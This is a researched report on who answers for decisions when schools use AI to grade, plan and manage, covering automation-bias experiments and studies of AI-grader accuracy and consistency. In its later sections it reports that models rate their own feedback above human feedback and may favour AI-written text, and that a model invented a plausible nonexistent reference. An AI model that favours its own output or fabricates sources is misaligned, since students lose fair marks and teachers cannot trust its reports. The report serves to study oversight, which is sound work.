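# Human accountability when AI shapes school management, grading and teaching

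## Who decides and who answers when a school uses AI

Schools, examination boards and universities have used statistical models for decades to score tests and to sort students by risk. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also used generative AI, which produces text or other content on request. A teacher can ask a chatbot for a lesson plan, a quiz, comments on thirty essays or a letter to a parent. A principal can ask it for a behaviour policy or a plan for students who have fallen behind. Much of this work is clerical, but some of it settles what happens to a particular child or member of staff, who may later want to know who made the decision, whether anyone can still change it, and who has to answer for it if it was wrong.

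Such decisions concern management, assessment or teaching, and the position of the person affected differs in each. Management covers staff, support and purchasing. A principal with twelve places in a reading programme might ask a chatbot to draft the list from test scores and attendance records. A child left off the list loses a term of help, and the parents will probably never learn that there was a list. Assessment covers marks, exams and findings of misconduct. A teacher might paste a history essay into marking software, which returns 11 out of 20. That mark matters little in a weekly exercise, but in a final exam it can decide whether a student gets a university place. An accusation of cheating can affect a student for years.

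Teaching decisions determine what a student does next. For example, a mathematics program can keep a twelve-year-old on fractions for another week while classmates begin algebra, and the child may lose time and access to harder material. Automatic adjustment is already common among teachers who use AI. In the 2024 teacher survey by the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, 39% of them had AI adjust the difficulty of materials automatically, according to Euronews (2025). People are least likely to recognise this kind of choice as a decision, and students who query their marks rarely challenge the exercises they are assigned.

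### How many teachers use AI, and for what

In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62% of 545 US schoolteachers questioned in April and May 2026 had used AI for their work. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports the same figure for classroom use, from a survey the trade newspaper ran between August and October. The figure was 61% in 2025 and 34% in 2023, so the steep rise seems to be over on this measure. The research institute RAND, which asked only about mathematics teaching, found a jump from 45% to 74% between 2025 and 2026, so wording and sampling clearly matter a good deal.

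Totals like these don't show the differences between tasks. For *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), Gallup surveyed more than 2,000 US teachers on how often they used AI for each part of the job. For an international comparison, Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions, summarises the OECD survey in *Using Artificial Intelligence*.

| Survey | Teachers counted | Planning | Administration | Grading |
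|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US, April 2025 | All teachers; use at least monthly | 37% | 28% | 16% |
| Ipsos, US, April–May 2026 | Those who have used AI for work | 52% | 42% | 15%, including written feedback |
| Education International, OECD average, 2024 data | Those who use AI in teaching | 64% | Not given | 26% |

The rows do not form a trend because their percentages are based on different groups of people. The 15% in the Ipsos row comes to about 9% of all teachers. But in every row, AI is used far less for grading than for planning. A state audit in Georgia is consistent with this, as 62% of the 13,679 teachers who responded never used AI for grading, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Survey finds mixed views on AI from Georgia teachers*.

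Figures for whole schools are scarcer. In the Ipsos survey, 44% of teachers said their school provided AI software, and 23% said it had a formal policy on how teachers may use AI. A researcher told Education Week (2025) that about half of the principals surveyed drafted communications with AI, and that principals also mentioned using it for recommendation letters, school policies and intervention programmes.

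### The case for AI help and the unions' case for caution

The most common argument for these tools is that they reduce teachers' workload. US teachers told Gallup that they work 50 hours a week on average, and those who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. In the Ipsos survey, which also included less frequent AI users, only 22% of users put the saving at three hours a week or more, and 14% reported no saving. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) cites a 31% cut in the time that secondary science teachers in England spent planning lessons and resources.

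Individual teachers differ as much as the surveys do on whether AI saves time. In Texas Public Radio's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, says AI cut the time she spends writing multiple-choice questions from an hour to five minutes. Joann Purcell, who teaches mathematics near Chicago, says she finds so many mistakes in AI-written questions that she might as well write them herself. Saving time on a task also doesn't necessarily shorten a teacher's week. In a YouGov poll of UK teachers, about 80% used AI but only 35% worked fewer hours, according to TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI*.

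Speed matters to students as well, since comments on an essay help most while the student still remembers writing it. Victor Lee, a Stanford education researcher quoted in *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Stephens, 2026), sees real promise in faster scoring and feedback, provided that teachers review the results and add their own comments. Human marking is also inconsistent. Two experienced teachers can give the same essay different marks, and one teacher may be harsher at the end of an evening than at the start. Software that applies one procedure to every essay could remove some of that variation, but it could also make the same mistake on every essay, and a chatbot may not return the same mark when a teacher asks twice.

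The unions do not reject AI outright. Doucet (2026), in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, a paper for Education International, approvingly cites guidance written jointly by the Scottish government and a teachers' union, which allows AI to support teaching but not to make decisions on behalf of teachers or schools. Doucet objects to the workload argument because AI may save teachers time on the wrong tasks. Research by the Alberta Teachers' Association found that teachers were doing less original design and repairing more machine-made material, and designing lessons is part of how teachers develop judgement. Students may also be affected. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reported on one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching, which found that AI can undermine learning and that students felt less motivated.

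Doucet also argues that when a ministry or school board signs a contract for AI software, it takes on the vendor's assumptions about what counts as data and which risks deserve attention, usually before any teacher has used the product. If the software then wrongly recommends a special-education pathway or a disciplinary step, Doucet sees an "accountability vacuum". The main evidence is a single case, the algorithm that adjusted British A-level grades in 2020, after which responsibility for the harm remained diffuse. The case shows that an institution can make a consequential decision by formula without having settled who answers for it, but not that AI always creates such a vacuum.

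### What accountability means

Accountability means that a person or body that those affected can find has a duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. A helpline that explains a mark but cannot change it does not meet this definition. Attributing the mark to "the system" does not meet it either, because that identifies no person or body.

Causing an outcome is different from being accountable for it. A developer who adjusts a language model may lower marks in a thousand schools without owing any student an explanation, while a head teacher who had no part in the error may owe one. Legal liability is narrower than accountability because it covers only what a court or regulator can enforce. A school can owe a student a corrected mark and an apology even when no court would award anything. The European Union and England's exam system each have their own rules on what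 can be enforced.

When a teacher approves 120 suggested marks late in the evening, the people who chose the software, set the deadline and decided how many essays one teacher should handle share accountability for those marks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The software predicts that a teacher would give a history essay 11, and the screen presents 11 as a recommendation. The teacher decides to accept it, and the gradebook executes the decision by publishing the mark. If the gradebook publishes marks that no teacher has opened, whoever chose that setting made the decision to accept them.

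### One mark, from developer to student

Suppose the essay deserved 15. The developer, the company that trained the underlying model, knows how it trained the model and how the model performs on general tests, but knows nothing about this essay or course. It can change the model, but only for everyone at once. Its choices also matter more than users tend to assume. Ali Etemad, an engineer at Queen's University in Canada, found that different training algorithms could make a model more or less biased even with the same data and model design. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* adds that end users rarely see such choices.

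The vendor, which is sometimes also the model's developer, turns the model into a marking product. It writes the instructions that the model follows and decides whether the teacher sees the suggested mark before reading the essay and what happens to marks that nobody checks. The vendor is in the best position to know how often the product goes wrong, because it can compare the software's marks with teachers' corrections across many schools.

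An education authority (a ministry, a school district or an exam board) buys or permits the product. Before signing, when it has more leverage than it will later, it can demand error rates for different groups of students and write audits and corrections into the contract. Buyers do not always use this leverage well. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* describes schools buying AI tools quickly, often with little independent evidence of their long-term effect on learning.

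The school decides which work goes through the software, how much time teachers have for checking and where a student can complain. Many schools seem to have left these questions open. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Ash and Senseman's report for Gallup, describes a survey of 2,069 US public-school teachers in early 2026. Of these teachers, 18% had formal guidance on any use of AI, and 58% had no guidance, formal or informal, on using it for grading and feedback.

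The teacher can read the essay and raise the grade from 11 to 15. She may know that the essay's odd central argument came out of a class discussion, which the software could not have known. But she cannot tell why the software gave it an 11, or whether the vendor switched to another model last week. The student knows what he meant and may be the first to suspect a mistake, but he can only ask about it, and he is unlikely to ask the right question if nobody has told him that software helped grade the essay.

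So most of the people who can see a single error cannot see a pattern of errors, and the body that controls the contract may see neither. It is therefore reasonable to divide responsibility among the teacher, the school, the authority and the vendor. The teacher answers for the mark, provided the school has given her the means to check it. The school always answers to the student, and it shares responsibility with the authority for the decision to use the software. The vendor answers to the authority for the error rate and for changes to the product. This division has to be put in writing because the technology does not guarantee it.

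### Where the human stands

Vendors and ministries often promise a "human in the loop". The term means that a person must approve or can change an automated output before it takes effect, but people sometimes apply it to arrangements that do not meet this definition.

A person who approves each output sees every essay and every suggested mark. This takes the most time but offers the best chance of catching the wrong 11. A person who handles exceptions sees only the cases that the software sets aside, for instance because its confidence is low or the essay is unusually short. This works for errors that the software can detect, but nobody reviews an essay that it misreads with high confidence.

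Reviewing totals means checking averages and distributions. This usually happens after the marks have gone out, in which case it falls outside the definition. Unlike the other positions, it lets a reviewer notice that one group's marks have dropped across a whole district, which a teacher with thirty essays cannot see. But errors can cancel out in an average. If the software gives ten students two points too many and ten others two points too few, the class average does not change, even though twenty students have the wrong mark.

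Wherever the person stands, oversight is real only if that person has information, time, competence and the authority to overrule.

Information means the student's work, the marking criteria and a usable reason for the output. A dashboard that shows only a number and a green tick does not provide this. A screen full of explanation may not provide it either, because a language model can produce a fluent justification that has little to do with the essay. Etemad has often asked a model for a reference and received a plausible paper that did not exist.

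A teacher who needs ten minutes to judge an essay needs 20 hours for 120 of them. If the school allows her two hours because the software "does the marking", she has one minute per essay, which is too little to judge it. A school that treats all the time saved by the software as free leaves teachers without the time they need to check its marks.

Competence means knowing the subject, the criteria and the tool's typical faults. A substitute teacher marking outside his own subject may know none of these. Training is spreading, but by October 2026 only 64% of US teachers in Education Week's survey had attended at least one session on AI, and one session is little training. Doucet expects checking to be weakest in underfunded schools, where teachers are least able to question the software's output.

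Teachers most plainly lack the authority to overrule an automated score when a rule makes that score final. They can also lose it gradually without any such rule. If they must justify a changed mark in writing to the deputy head but can accept the software's mark without explanation, they will learn to accept it. And if school leaders don't say whether teachers may depart from the software, a teacher takes a personal risk each time she does.

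A person can have all of these and still let the wrong mark through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. The 11 is already on the screen when the teacher starts reading, so it is easy to read the essay as an 11. Good software makes this worse in one respect, because someone who has found two bad marks in two hundred has little reason to read the next essay closely. Yet a good record is an imperfect guide to the next case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that leading AI systems can manage some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. An experiment in Greece measured how far teachers resist the number on the screen by giving them wrong AI grades to correct.

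## Do teachers correct wrong AI grades? An experiment in Greece

Requiring a teacher to approve automated marks protects students from wrong ones only if teachers correct the errors they see. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Every teacher saw a piece of student work with a wrong mark. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, others that an AI system had, and all of them then gave their own. When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it less fully if they thought it came from AI, but when it was too high, the stated source made no clear difference.

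### How the experiment worked

The researchers invited teachers from regular day schools through official email lists, school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Each teacher received an exercise from their own field, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. The student's work had five parts and came with a list of which were right and which were wrong. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10.

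A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of four versions. The suggested mark was always 5, but it was labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's, and it was either too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh versions, four of the five parts were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was three marks too low. In the lenient versions, only one part was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested 5 was three marks too high.

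The main measure was the "grading fairness gap", the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. With a fair mark of 8, leaving the harsh 5 unchanged gives a gap of 3, and raising it to either 7 or 9 gives a gap of 1.

### What a 22% larger gap means in marks

The results that Goulas and colleagues report, rounded to two decimals, are these:

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
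|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The 22% in the paper's abstract is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the 1.38 under the colleague label. The adjustment accounts for subject, county and teachers' characteristics, such as age and usual leniency. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. The effect has the same direction either way, but its size depends somewhat on the statistical model.

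A difference of 0.3 of a mark out of 10 would matter mainly to students near a grade boundary, but this average can hide larger errors. Every teacher might have given 0.3 of a mark less, or one additional teacher in ten might have left the 5 unchanged while the others corrected it fully. The second possibility is much worse for the affected students, because each would lose three marks.

The results for a colleague's grades are almost as worrying as those for an AI's. Assuming no teacher went above the fair mark, teachers raised a colleague's 5 to about 6.6 on average and an AI's 5 to about 6.4, when the list in front of them pointed to 8. Most of the remaining error therefore did not come from the AI label. Some teachers may have been influenced by the number already on the screen, and some may mark more strictly than the list implied. The experiment cannot separate the two because no group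 marked the work without a suggestion.

In the lenient version, teachers left the student nearly two marks too many under either label. The interval for the label's effect is wide enough to include an AI effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so the label may still matter for generous errors. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous errors. A student with three marks too few has a reason to complain, and if teachers are less ready to correct such errors when AI makes them, students have to do more of the checking.

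Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered the experiment in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. However, their public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, describes a plan for 600 participants in two groups, one for each label, and does not mention harsh and lenient errors. It also describes the outcome as closeness to the first grader's mark. The later change of outcome matters little, because for any mark between 5 and 8 the distance from the suggestion and the distance from the fair mark add up to 3. The unregistered contrast between harsh and lenient errors most needs to be repeated.

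### Which teachers deferred, and the proposed reasons

For harsh marks, the AI label widened the gap by 0.46 among teachers under 51, by 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, by 0.53 among humanities teachers and by 0.49 among those who rated their technological skills highly. The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those who rated their technological skills lower.

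Monash University's news release *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* states flatly that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Goulas and colleagues are more careful in the paper. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ, and the intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age. "Low" technological confidence is also relative. The median self-rating was 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so a teacher could rate her own skills highly and still fall in the lower half.

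After marking, the teachers rated the supposed first marker on ability, responsibility, fairness, good intent and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. They rated the AI below the colleague, by around two points on some qualities in the lenient version. Their general views of AI grading were also lukewarm, averaging almost exactly zero on the same −5 to 5 scale for belief that AI can grade fairly, −1.0 for willingness to let it grade and −1.3 for its ethical acceptability. Yet 48% used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. About three quarters of the written reservations concerned the student's circumstances, such as illness or family trouble. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

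The authors suggest that people defer to a grader they distrust because its strictness looks like competence. They support this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through another measured factor. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks, and that perceived responsibility, meaning that the grader answers for its decisions, accounts for 47%. The shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap.

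The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the main result. A computer assigned the label and the direction of the error at random, so the experiment tests their effects, but teachers' beliefs about competence were not assigned. Teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, and someone who has just let a 5 stand has a motive to call the grader capable. The paper also seems to contradict itself, because it reports that teachers thought the human grader more able in both versions, then attributes the harsh result to the AI's higher perceived ability. It calls the mediation evidence suggestive, which seems the most one can say for it.

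### How far the result applies to real marking

Each teacher marked one hypothetical piece of work in a survey that took a median of seven minutes. No student received the mark, no parent could query it, and the "AI" grade was only labelled as such. This could bias the result in either direction. In real grading, teachers may check more carefully because they will face the student, or less carefully because they have already marked dozens of essays that evening. The list of right and wrong parts certainly made the task easier than judging a real essay, where a teacher has to find the error before deciding whether to correct it.

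Automation bias may depend a good deal on the stakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments on this bias and finds much weaker evidence of it where experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Several of the experiments that showed clear automation bias used paid online participants, who gain by finishing quickly. The Greek teachers fall between these groups, since they were experts marking their own subject but had nothing to lose by being wrong.

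All the teachers in the sample came from Greece. They were older than Greek teachers in general (49 on average, against 40) and more educated (8% held a doctorate, against about 2%). If the subgroup pattern is real, the age difference would make the measured effect too small and the education difference would make it too large. Each teacher saw only one suggestion, so the experiment cannot show whether people become warier of a tool after catching it in a mistake.

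A trial at the University of Michigan tested a working AI tool on real essays. The software suggested feedback based on the marking criteria, and teaching assistants could keep, edit or discard it. University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* reports that the assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments and corrected the other 12%. Among the 354 students, those who received the AI-assisted feedback revised their essays better, a gain roughly equal to moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile. So graders do overrule software in practice, and students can benefit from the combination. But these figures don't show how many of the judgments the assistants accepted were wrong. The Greek experiment can measure how often teachers accept wrong marks because the researchers knew that every suggested mark was wrong.

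### Evidence that people trust AI too much, and too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates automation bias with a larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 US online workers checked suggestions labelled as AI output. The workers compared a carbon emissions figure with a table from a company report and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves to control the errors in them.

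Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half and missed more errors, which fits the worry that teachers will accept a mark if changing it means extra work. However, they also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. In marking, the effect on accuracy would depend on how often the software is wrong, and good average accuracy wouldn't help a student whose wrong mark went uncorrected.

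The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. In marking, the equivalents would be a wrongly added total and a misapplied criterion. Software that grades essays is more likely to misapply a criterion.

Participants who liked AI let more errors through than sceptics did, but this is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey. Every suggestion carried the AI label, so the experiment also could not show whether people would have treated a colleague's suggestion differently, a comparison that only the Greek experiment makes.

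Doctors, by contrast, often trust AI too little. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal about hypothetical patients with possible urinary tract infections. Some doctors received it as an AI prediction and others as the result of a familiar dipstick test with the same accuracy. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

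These results contradict the Greek one less directly than they seem to. The doctors failed to use helpful information from the AI, whereas the teachers were given a wrong mark that they should have ignored. The studies also compared AI with different alternatives, and a doctor may trust a dipstick more than a teacher trusts a colleague's marking. A good reviewer has to accept correct suggestions as well as reject wrong ones, but the Greek experiment tested only rejection. A school therefore cannot assume that its teachers trust AI marks too much or too little. To find out, it would have to mix known errors, both harsh and lenient, with correct marks and count how often teachers change each kind.

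### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest change is to have teachers decide before they see the AI's suggestion. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment, trainee teachers who did this were less swayed by misleading advice, though they were answering multiple-choice questions about classroom scenarios, not marking real work. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues found no such benefit when 59 trainee teachers predicted students' final grades from records such as absences and earlier results. Those who predicted first were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's prediction straight away, and they felt less confident. The sample was small, and the researchers had not chosen the AI's predictions to mislead. Deciding first probably helps most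 when the advice is bad, but teachers must then do all the marking themselves, which removes much of the time saving that schools buy the software for.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports an experiment outside education in which people who had been told that the AI could err took on less of its bias. At the end, 93% of them reported having noticed errors, against 82% of those who had not been warned. But teachers must also correct the errors they notice, and the Greek teachers had the right answer in front of them. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a chance at a bonus for accuracy. This did not help, but the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%.

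Software can also withhold its suggestion when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that doing this with clinicians reduced the harm from bad advice overall but led them to miss more conditions that were present (false negatives). An interface change can therefore replace one kind of error with another, and a school would need to know which students the new errors affect.

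Goulas and colleagues have registered two follow-up trials, and neither registry entry lists results. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025) describes a plan to show about 1,500 teachers no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI marks are accurate and some are not. The trial would add the group without AI marks that the first experiment lacked, and would show whether a reason helps teachers tell good marks from bad ones. For *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali planned to give 3,000 teachers a real student's handwritten answers. A third would mark without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant set by the researchers to be either fair or harsh. The trial also varies the student's name to find out whether AI reduces or increases bias in marking.

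The team was still developing its training programme on AI oversight in August 2026, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Megalokonomou thinks telling teachers that AI can be wrong is not enough, so she wants the programme to show them when their own judgment is likely to fail. Even good training would help only where a teacher looks at the mark before the student receives it.

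## Classroom grading that can run without the teacher

One setting in a grading program can determine whether a teacher sees a mark before the student does. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026) describes using such a setting and then removing it. Swanson, an engineering teacher, returned from two days of field trips in 2024 to about 450 ungraded assignments. Giving credit for completion would have cleared the backlog but left students' mistakes uncorrected, so Swanson built an AI tool that could assess designs, code and photographs of physical work.

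### What changed when the teacher removed automatic return

At first, when a student submitted an assignment, the AI compared it with the instructions, handouts and grading rubric, then drafted a grade and a comment. The tool sent both to the student without any action by Swanson, including for late work. Then a student thanked Swanson for an encouraging comment that had led him to redo the assignment and resubmit it. The comment was accurate and had helped, but Swanson had never seen it, and the student believed that his teacher had written it.

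In April 2026 Swanson removed the tool's automatic return of graded work. The AI still drafts each grade and comment, but the tool now holds them on a review screen, where Swanson can edit, override, reject or return them. Students see nothing until Swanson returns the work. A school administrator added that the syllabus should tell students and parents about the AI, and that the teacher should regrade by hand any mark that a student contests.

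The review screen gives teachers back the power to stop a wrong mark, but they can still approve a whole batch without reading it. Swanson says that to review a mark, the teacher has to check the work against the rubric.

The tool has sometimes taken off points for work it missed, usually when a screenshot left out part of the page or the handwriting was barely visible. Students complained, and Swanson gave the points back. They were more willing to tell Swanson that the AI had made a mistake than that Swanson had, which is an advantage of having AI draft the grade. But they can only do this if they know AI drafted it. In a 2024 Education Week survey cited in Edutopia's *What Worries Me About Teachers' Use of AI* (2026), 48% of educators thought it unnecessary to disclose using AI for grading and feedback.

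### When AI also sets the task and writes the answer

Returning graded work automatically removes the teacher from one step, but much more information about the student is lost if AI drafts the task, the student uses AI to answer it, AI grades the answer and the teacher approves the grade.

Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot for an essay question on the causes of the First World War. If she wrote the question herself, she might remember that in last week's lesson half the class blamed the war entirely on the assassination in Sarajevo, and ask something that would expose this mistake. The chatbot has no record of that lesson unless she describes it, but its question still looks normal because it resembles textbook questions.

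A student then has a chatbot write the essay. His own essay would have shown whether he still held the Sarajevo view and how well he could build an argument. The chatbot's essay shows neither, but it looks like the work of someone who has prepared well. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) gives an idea of how much such an essay can hide. Three university students of Korean scored six essays by school students and 24 that AI had been asked to write at elementary, middle and high-school level. The school students' average rose by 21.5 points out of 100 from elementary to high school, while the AI essays showed no such steady rise. The AI essays also scored 18.35 points higher overall, and nearly half of that gap came from correct spelling and suitable register. Thirty essays are far too few for a general estimate, but a teacher who reads only the chatbot's essay loses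 many of the signs of the student's level.

The grading software receives the essay without any of this history. It might return 14 out of 20 and a comment about using more evidence. Such a mark rarely surprises anyone, partly because AI graders tend to give middling marks, a pattern the University of Cambridge describes in *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*.

The teacher now has a sensible question, a competent essay and an unremarkable mark, so nothing prompts her to look more closely. If she approves the marks without reading the essays, she also misses what she would have learned about the class from reading all thirty. The English teacher who wrote the Edutopia article gives this as a reason for reading students' work personally.

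Every step may have worked as intended. Fourteen may be a fair mark for that essay, and a second marker might well confirm it, but the mark doesn't show what the student knows. More accurate grading cannot solve this. The teacher needs something the student produced unaided, such as writing done in class or a short conversation about the essay.

Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, describe how the loop could reinforce itself. If AI graders prefer AI-written answers, students have a reason to rely on AI more, and teachers may mistake the rising scores for learning. How often all four steps occur together is unknown. Teachers use AI much less for grading than for planning, so the full loop is probably much rarer than its first two steps.

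### Do AI graders favour AI-written answers?

Park and Han's human readers also gave AI-written essays more points, so a high mark from an AI grader does not prove favouritism. Favouritism would mean that AI graders prefer AI text more strongly than people do, as models seem to outside grading. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between comparable items, some described in AI prose and some in human prose, and picked the AI-described items more often than people did. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found that models shared this preference but did not detectably favour their own writing over that of other models. If the same holds for grading, a school would gain little by grading with a different company's model from the one its students use.

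The evidence on whether AI graders favour AI-written text is mixed. Al Zubaer and colleagues asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and three human examiners to rank short answers in macroeconomics. The researchers added an AI-written answer to 39 of the 60 sets without telling the examiners. GPT-4 showed no consistent preference for these answers, although it favoured longer answers when it awarded points. The answers averaged only about 275 characters, and an older model wrote the AI ones, so the result may not apply to essays by current chatbots. But *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that AI essay scoring tends to rate GPT-generated text above human writing. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which concerns feedback rather than students' answers, models rated their own comments higher, and teaching assistants' comments lower, than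 human experts did.

The evidence is stronger that AI graders reward a certain style, whoever wrote the text. All three models in the Cambridge study rewarded length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences more than the human examiners did. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that informal or non-native style lowered AI marks for essays, but had far less effect in mathematics and programming. A student who writes plainly and without help could therefore score below a classmate who has the same ideas but uses a chatbot to polish the writing. ETS, a large testing organisation, considers the problem most relevant to unsupervised assignments, where schools have little control over the use of AI.

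### How accurate and consistent are the marks?

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) measured consistency separately from agreement with a human, because a grader can be consistently wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, graded handwritten university exams in Arabic and English. When it regraded 15 papers a week later, the two sets of marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 means perfect consistency. On a separate sample of 20 papers, it did worst on drawings, and its marks averaged 0.68 out of 20 higher than those of AlGhamdi, who taught the course and was the only human grader.

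The Cambridge team tested three models, including the latest versions of Claude and ChatGPT as of April 2026, on 761 psychology essays from three universities. Each model gave the same or similar marks on repeated runs, but they matched the human degree class for only 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The models typically gave several points less than people did to an essay that people had marked at 75 out of 100, and several points more to one marked at 50. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models gave short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than human raters did. A school cannot correct such errors by adding the same number of points to every mark, because strong and weak essays need opposite adjustments.

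Some models are much less stable. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) used four OpenAI models to grade 23 students' work on one machine-learning assignment, with five runs per model. With gpt-4.1, 65.2% of students received the same total every time, and no student's totals differed by more than one point. With the newer gpt-5, only 13.0% of students received the same total every time, and the largest difference was five points. The researchers attribute this mainly to "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is, which they could set to zero for gpt-4.1 but not for gpt-5. So an upgrade to a more capable model can make grading less consistent.

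*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that marks depended on what the model had graded earlier in the same session, and recommends a fresh session for each student. In a Turkish study described by Libnanews, four AI tools graded mathematics answers by 196 students and matched teachers' marks exactly in only about three in ten cases. The tools' marks also changed when the researchers resubmitted the same work. Teachers could also disagree with each other, so not every mismatch was an AI error.

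AI graders do better when the answers are short and the criteria are clear. For medical short answers, *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* found that the best models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with each other. In the machine-learning course, two instructors graded the same five students' work, and the AI agreed with each instructor at least as closely as the instructors agreed with each other.

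### What an approval rate leaves open

Vendors can count how often teachers accept the grades an AI suggests. Agilix Labs' *Teacher acceptance of AI-suggested grades has grown from 48% to 63%* (2026) reports that teachers using BusyBee, the company's grading assistant, approved 48% of its suggestions without edits at launch and 63% a year later. The figures come from 3 million pieces of schoolwork. Agilix Labs takes the rise as evidence of growing trust but gives no error rates.

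The approval rate could have risen because the software graded better or because teachers checked less. Out of every 100 suggestions, teachers edited 52 at launch and 37 a year later. Suppose all 52 edits corrected real errors. A year later, the software may have made only 37 errors, all of which teachers corrected, or it may still have made 52, of which teachers corrected 37 and left 15 uncorrected. The approval rate is 63% in both cases. Teachers who disliked the tool may also have stopped using it, others may have learned to write clearer rubrics, and some edits may only have changed the wording of a comment.

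The Greek researchers knowingly gave teachers wrong marks, and a school could do the same to tell whether the software is grading better or teachers are checking less. It would add wrong marks to the review queue, using answers whose correct mark two teachers had already agreed on. In the first case above, teachers would correct nearly all the planted errors, and in the second about 71% (37 out of 52). If the approval rate rises while teachers keep catching the same share of planted errors, the software has probably improved. If they catch a smaller share, they are checking less carefully, whether or not the software has improved.

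The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones, both harsh and lenient. A test made up of obvious slips would overstate how many errors teachers catch, since people in the emissions experiment caught wrong digits far more often than misapplied rules. Teachers should know that the school runs such tests, but not which marks are planted, and the software must replace each planted mark before a student can see it. If teachers catch 70 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate probably lies between about 61% and 79%. That is precise enough to judge a school's procedure, but five planted errors would be far too few to judge one teacher.

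A teacher who grades 30 pieces of work a year from each of 100 students gives 3,000 marks. If 10% of the AI's suggested marks are wrong, 300 need correcting. The table shows how many wrong marks reach students depending on the share the teacher catches, assuming the teacher edits only wrong marks.

| Wrong suggestions | Catch rate | Errors corrected | Errors left | Approved unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
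| 300 (10%) | 90% | 270 | 30 | 91% |
| 300 (10%) | 60% | 180 | 120 | 94% |
| 300 (10%) | 30% | 90 | 210 | 97% |
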